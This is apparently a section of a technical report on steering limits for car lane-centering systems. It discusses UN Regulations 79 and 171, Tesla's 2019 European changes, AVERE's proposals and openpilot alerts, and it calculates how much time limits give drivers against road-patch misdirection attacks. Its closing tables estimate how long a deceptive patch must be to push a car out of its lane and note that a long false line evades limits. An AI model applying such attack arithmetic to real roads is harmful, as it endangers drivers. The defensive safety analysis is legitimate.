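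In the appendices to its 2018 hazard analysis, NHTSA found no recall that it could attribute directly to lane keeping or lane centering, and reviewed 12 owner complaints from a keyword search. Far fewer cars had such systems then, so these findings are weak evidence about cars on the road today.

None of these cases is known to have involved a deliberately altered road. Researchers carried out all the misdirection attacks in the published experiments, and none of those is a well-documented attack on the public. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a driver whose car follows a false lane would see at most some dirty asphalt and would probably report a fault.

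Crash data may not settle the question either. Under a UN rule in force since October 2022, new cars will record what their driver assistance was doing in the last 5 seconds before a collision. These records can show that lane centering was steering, but investigators would also need the camera images or a close look at the road surface to find out why it steered that way.

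## How tight a limit would have to be, and what it would cost

Attentive drivers often steer back within about a second, while a distracted driver may need 2.5 seconds or far longer. Each of these times implies a steering limit that would keep the car in its lane until the driver acts. At a constant lateral acceleration a, the car moves a T² / 2 sideways in T seconds. To stay within the lane margin m, the limit has to satisfy

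a ≤ 2m / T²

On a US highway, where m is 0.735 m, this gives 1.47 m/s² for 1 second and 0.24 m/s² for 2.5 seconds.

The limit also determines which bends the car can follow, because a bend of radius R requires a lateral acceleration of v² / R. At 29 m/s (65 mph), a limit of 1.47 m/s² allows curves down to a radius of about 570 m, and a limit of 0.24 m/s² allows curves down to about 3.6 km. Most drivers would call a road with a 3.6 km radius straight, because the car turns by less than half a degree per second.

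With these limits, the car is just touching the line when the driver steers back, and it is still moving sideways. If the driver corrects with a lateral acceleration b, the drift ends inside the line only if

a (1 + a / b) ≤ 2m / T²

The table assumes a correction of 3 m/s².

| Driver steers back after | Limit to reach the line no sooner | Tightest curve at 65 mph | Limit to stop inside the line | Tightest curve at 65 mph |
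|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s | 3.0 m/s² | 280 m | 1.9 m/s² | 450 m |
| 1.0 s | 1.47 m/s² | 570 m | 1.1 m/s² | 780 m |
| 1.5 s | 0.65 m/s² | 1.3 km | 0.55 m/s² | 1.5 km |
| 2.5 s | 0.24 m/s² | 3.6 km | 0.22 m/s² | 3.8 km |

UN Regulation 79 rules out the lower half of this table. At 100–130 km/h, a manufacturer has to declare a maximum lateral acceleration of at least 0.8 m/s², more than three times the 0.24 m/s² limit needed to protect a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react. At exactly 0.8 m/s², a car would reach the lane line on a highway after 1.36 seconds.

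A lateral acceleration limit of 1.47 m/s² is legal, and some cars already stay below it. openpilot reaches only about 1.20 m/s² on a 2019 Volkswagen Caddy.

But a limit of 1.47 m/s² gives the driver a full second only on a straight road. On the tightest bend the system can follow, an attack towards the outside can remove the 1.47 m/s² that the car needs to follow the bend and add the same amount in the opposite direction, so the car reaches the line after about 0.7 seconds. To guarantee 1 second there as well, the limit would have to be halved to about 0.74 m/s², which is slightly less than Regulation 79 allows at that speed.

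A stricter jerk limit would give the driver more time with less loss of the car's ability to follow curves. The formula assumes that the car reaches full lateral acceleration instantly. Regulation 79 permits this for values up to 2.5 m/s² because it averages jerk over half a second. If jerk could never exceed 5 m/s³, even for a moment, an acceleration limit as high as about 2.55 m/s² would give the driver 1 second on a straight road. The car could then follow curves with radii down to 330 m at 65 mph. The change would make almost no difference for a driver who needs 2.5 seconds.

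Very low limits are also a problem on ordinary roads, which slope to the side. On a 2% side slope, a car limited by torque needs the equivalent of about 0.2 m/s² just to drive straight. A limit of 0.24 m/s² would leave it almost nothing for steering uphill. An attack that steers downhill would be helped by the slope and could reach the line after about 1.8 seconds instead of 2.5.

### Running wide without an attacker

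A tight limit makes the car leave its lane on real bends. Suppose the limit is 0.24 m/s² and the car enters a bend of 500 m radius at 65 mph, where staying in the lane takes 1.7 m/s² of lateral acceleration. If the bend starts abruptly and nobody helps with the steering, the car crosses the outer line after about 1.0 second. The limit that protects a driver who reacts slowly from an attack on a straight road gives the same driver only a second to respond on this bend, every time they drive it. With a limit of 1.47 m/s², the car takes 2.6 seconds to cross the line.

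Even the present ceiling has this effect on tighter bends, such as the 190 m radius bend in the 2023 simulator study. The system could follow that bend at up to 86 km/h with a limit of 3 m/s², 60 km/h with a limit of 1.47 m/s², and 24 km/h with a limit of 0.24 m/s².

### Tesla's European change

In 2019 Tesla reduced how far Autopilot may turn the steering wheel in Europe. Electrek's *Tesla nerfs Autopilot in Europe due to new regulations* quotes the release notes as saying that this "may reduce Autosteer's ability to complete sharp turns". It also reports that Tesla confirmed making the changes to comply with Regulation 79. The Drive's *Tesla Limits Autopilot In Europe Due To New UN/ECE Regulations* lists 30 affected countries and territories and links the smaller steering angle to the 3 m/s² limit.

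In December 2019 Tesla emailed European owners of the Model S and Model X to warn them that the reduced limit can affect the car's ability to take curves or stay in its lane, and that the driver may have to act. Electrek's *Tesla is nerfing Autopilot for Model S/X in Europe* (2019) reproduces the email. Tesla called the requirements disappointing and promised to keep campaigning against them.

Tesla gave neither the old limit nor the new one. Electrek reported that some European Model 3 owners, whose cars had complied from the start, had already complained that Autosteer was more restricted, especially off highways. A lateral acceleration cap would be most noticeable there. At 80 km/h, a car limited to 3 m/s² can't follow a bend with a radius under 165 m, and many country roads have such bends.

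Owners' complaints and an email from a company that opposed the rule show that drivers notice a ceiling of 3 m/s², and the 1-second limit is only half that. The complaints and the email are poor evidence of how often drivers had to intervene.

### AVERE's proposals at the UN

AVERE, an electric-vehicle association with a member company that was struggling with the limits, tried to have them changed. It submitted its first proposal to the UN working party on automated vehicles in July 2019.

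| Date | What AVERE proposed for lane keeping |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | different lateral acceleration values, and permission for the car to change speed in the curve test |
| November 2019 | up to 4 m/s² at speeds up to 80 km/h, if there is no heavy rain and the air is warmer than 4 °C |
| February 2020 | 4 m/s² up to 60 km/h, falling evenly to 3 m/s² at 80 km/h |
| September and November 2020 | up to 40% above 3 m/s² for at most two seconds, where a bend tightens unexpectedly |

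In September 2019 AVERE supported its case with videos, simulations and fleet data, and Tesla organised a driving demonstration. GlobalAutoRegs lists a joint presentation by AVERE and Tesla about the limits and real-world driving. The countries were open to changing the rules based on experience if someone could assure safety.

By February 2020 the working party was divided. The European Commission, South Korea, the United Kingdom and OICA, the international association of car makers, supported AVERE. Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had concerns. According to the session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, the Dutch expert argued that the manufacturer's problems came from its own design choices, not the regulation.

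The reports don't specify those choices. The car may not have slowed down enough for bends. A car limited to a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² can follow any bend if it drives slowly enough, and AVERE's first proposal was partly about changing speed.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, AVERE wanted the two-second allowance because a car that suddenly reaches its limit in a bend may surprise its driver and the drivers behind. In February 2021 the Netherlands objected that the change could cause drivers to lose track of what the system is doing (mode confusion) and to trust it too much (overreliance). France, the European Commission and the United Kingdom supported the change. Germany suggested a task force, and the working party put the proposal on hold. AVERE withdrew it in autumn 2021.

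The argument about overreliance had come up before, when the working party was choosing the minimum values. The draft required systems to be capable of at least 1 m/s² at 100–130 km/h, but OICA asked for 0.8 m/s². According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Justification for an acceleration greater than 1.0 m/s²*, one reason was that OICA thought drivers would be less likely to rely too much on a weaker system or misunderstand its limits. The regulation now contains the lower value.

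This argument has some merit, because a driver who regularly has to help in bends is more likely to keep their hands on the wheel. But it holds only if the system reaches its limits often enough for the driver to expect it, unlike in the simulator study, where the system steered faultlessly until the bend.

For an attack on a straight road, the outcome of the dispute mattered less than one would expect from the figures. At 4.2 m/s² (40% above the ceiling), a car that makes full use of the half-second jerk average reaches the highway line after 0.74 seconds, compared with 0.76 seconds at 3 m/s². The difference is larger after two seconds, when the car would be 6.9 m off its path instead of 5.6 m. A two-second allowance covers the whole drift out of the lane and across the next one.

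Regulation 171 later allowed more than 3 m/s² under certain conditions. UNECE says a car might need this, for example, to avoid disturbing traffic flow. The regulation also requires the system to be able to adapt its speed to the road's curvature.

### Alerts at the limit

openpilot's documentation is open about the cost of its torque limits. *Limitations* warns that openpilot may not work as intended in sharp curves, such as on-ramps, off-ramps and intersections, because comma.ai deliberately limits its steering torque. When a bend needs more than that, the screen shows "Take Control" and "Turn Exceeds Steering Limit", with a repeated sound.

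The Camry's limit is about 2.37 m/s², which openpilot reaches at 65 mph in bends with a radius below about 355 m. With a limit of 1.47 m/s², it would reach the limit in bends with a radius below 570 m. If the alert becomes routine, drivers may stop treating it as urgent.

Tesla's software has similar alerts. According to Tessie's third-party list of Tesla alerts, if Autopilot requests a larger steering angle than the car permits at its current speed, Autopilot disengages and a chime sounds (*APP_w040_autopilotAngleSaturated*). If Autopilot tries to turn the wheel too quickly, which may happen at high speed on roads with sharp curves, it stays on with limited function (*APP_w041_autopilotRateSaturated*). Tessie gives an incidence below 0.01% for both alerts, so Tesla's current limits don't seem to interfere much with normal driving.

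### Limits that vary with the situation

A fixed limit has to be loose enough for the sharpest bend, even on a straight road. A limit that changes with the situation could be tight where the car needs little steering and looser elsewhere, but it protects against a misdirection attack only if the attacker can't loosen it by deceiving the camera.

#### Speed

The simplest variable limit depends on the car's measured speed. AVERE's published proposal from February 2020 takes this approach for lateral acceleration, although it was meant to loosen the limit at low speed. Tesla's angle limit and openpilot's limits for angle-steered cars also depend on speed.

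A stricter limit could allow 3 m/s² up to 80 km/h and fall to 1.47 m/s² at highway speed. In an attack on a straight highway, drivers would have about 1 second before the car reached the lane line. Country roads would be no harder to follow than now. Lane keeping would lose the most capability on tight highway bends and on ramps that drivers take fast.

The limit doesn't depend on the camera, because the car measures speed at its wheels. But it protects drivers least on narrow local roads, where a car accelerating sideways at 3 m/s² can reach the lane line in about half a second.

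A low limit is much more practical if the car slows down for bends. The 500 m bend is too tight for a 1.47 m/s² limit at 65 mph, but the car can follow it at 61 mph. With a limit of 0.8 m/s² it would have to slow to 45 mph, and with 0.24 m/s² to 24 mph, which would be dangerous on a highway. The system needs a camera or a map to detect the bend in advance. If an attack hides the bend, the car arrives too fast and runs wide, but the steering limit still holds.

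#### Hands on the wheel

A lateral acceleration limit of about 1.9 m/s² stops the drift inside the highway line if the driver has hands on the wheel and steers back after 0.7 seconds. If the driver has hands off the wheel and steers back after 1.14 seconds, the limit has to be about 0.9 m/s². A system could switch between these two values and still satisfy the UN minimum.

Regulation 171 has a rule of this kind at the upper end, where a car may exceed 3 m/s² only while no inattention warning is active. The rule takes effect slowly because the first hands-on request may come 5 to 10 seconds after the driver lets go. No published design seems to lower the ordinary limit as soon as the driver's hands leave the wheel, so the two values here are only calculations.

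The difficult case is a driver who lets go of the wheel in the middle of a bend. If the limit drops at that moment, the car runs wide while nobody is steering. The system would have to keep the old limit until the bend ends, or slow the car before lowering the limit. In the related case where a driver overrides the system's speed control, UNECE suggests keeping the steering assistance on while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

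A patch on the road can't affect a sensor in the steering wheel, so this limit also works without the camera. But the driver can fool the sensor. Euro NCAP (2018), the European car safety rating programme, found that a gentle touch satisfied the hands-off warning in a Tesla Model S, whether or not the driver was in control.

#### The curvature already being driven

A limit on the *change* from the current curve would slow outward attacks in bends. The UN lane-change rules work this way, but they depend on the lane's curvature, which a car normally gets from its camera.

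The car could instead use its motion sensors to keep a running average of its lateral acceleration over roughly the last 5 seconds, and allow the system to differ from this average by at most 1 m/s². In a steady 500 m bend at 65 mph, an outward attack would take about 1.2 seconds to push the car over the line, compared with 0.7 seconds under the UN limits.

With such a limit, if a bend starts abruptly, the car at first gets only 1 m/s² of the 1.7 m/s² it needs, and it crosses the outer line after about 1.6 seconds. Bends that tighten gradually cause less trouble. An attack can also move the limit, because as it turns the car, the average moves in the same direction by 0.2 m/s² every second, and the limit moves with the average. The attack can therefore keep increasing the acceleration for as long as it lasts.

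A stored map would give the curvature independently of both the camera and the car's recent motion. There is a precedent for this in Regulation 79, which requires a car to confirm by at least two independent means that it is on a suitable road before it may offer automatic lane changes (UNECE, 2019). Roadworks and outdated maps would still cause errors, so the limit would need some tolerance.

#### Accumulated deviation

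The most direct protection would be to stop the system once the car has moved, say, half a metre from where it should be. Unlike the other limits, this would bound the harm. But the system would need a measurement of where the car should be, which normally comes from the same camera that the attack deceives.

Motion sensors measure how far the car has departed from a straight line, but they don't detect whether the road bends too. On a 3.6 km curve at 65 mph, a car that follows its lane perfectly moves 0.735 m away from a straight line in 2.5 seconds, the same as a car drifting at 0.24 m/s² on a straight road. A limit based only on these sensors and tight enough to catch that drift would switch lane centering off in almost every bend. To distinguish a drift from a bend, the car would need a precise map and a position accurate to a few decimetres.

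Switching off at a certain deviation also conflicts with what regulators want in normal driving. UNECE requires the system to keep assisting if the car reaches its declared maximum lateral acceleration and a front tyre starts to cross the line while the driver isn't steering. This is sensible in a bend, where suddenly losing steering assistance would make things worse. In 2020, according to GlobalAutoRegs, car makers and suppliers proposed clarifying that continued support may not be possible once the car has drifted so far that it can no longer recognise the lane, but they withdrew the text.

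### Why slower steering does not stop the drift

A limit on how fast the steering may change has no effect on where the car ends up if the system keeps detecting the false lane. With a constant jerk J, the deviation is J t³ / 6, which grows for as long as the attack lasts. A jerk limit alone would have to be below about 0.28 m/s³ to keep the car off the highway line for 2.5 seconds, and the car would still be 5.9 m off its path after 5 seconds.

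Such a low jerk limit would also make normal bends difficult. At 65 mph, the car would need 6 seconds, or about 170 m of road, to reach the steering angle for a bend with a 500 m radius.

Doubling the time the car takes to reach the lane line requires cutting a jerk limit to one eighth of its value, or an acceleration limit to one quarter.

A tighter limit reliably forces the attacker to deceive the camera over a longer stretch of road. Suppose the driver does nothing, but the system detects the true lane as soon as the car passes the patch and steers back as hard as the limit allows. The car stays within the highway margin m if the deception lasts no longer than √(m / a), where a is the lateral acceleration limit.

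| Lateral acceleration limit | Longest deception that keeps the car in its lane | Road covered at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m/s² | 0.49 s | 14 m |
| 1.47 m/s² | 0.71 s | 21 m |
| 0.8 m/s² | 0.96 s | 28 m |
| 0.24 m/s² | 1.77 s | 51 m |

(These figures assume that the steering reverses instantly. A real car takes longer, so a somewhat shorter patch would be enough to push it out.)

By this arithmetic, a limit below about 0.48 m/s² would make the 36 m patch that Sato and colleagues designed harmless at 65 mph, even with an inattentive driver. But Regulation 79 doesn't allow a limit that low at this speed.

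An attacker could respond with a longer patch, or several in a row. If someone paints a false lane line a few hundred metres long, the car can follow it at a very gentle angle without coming near any limit.
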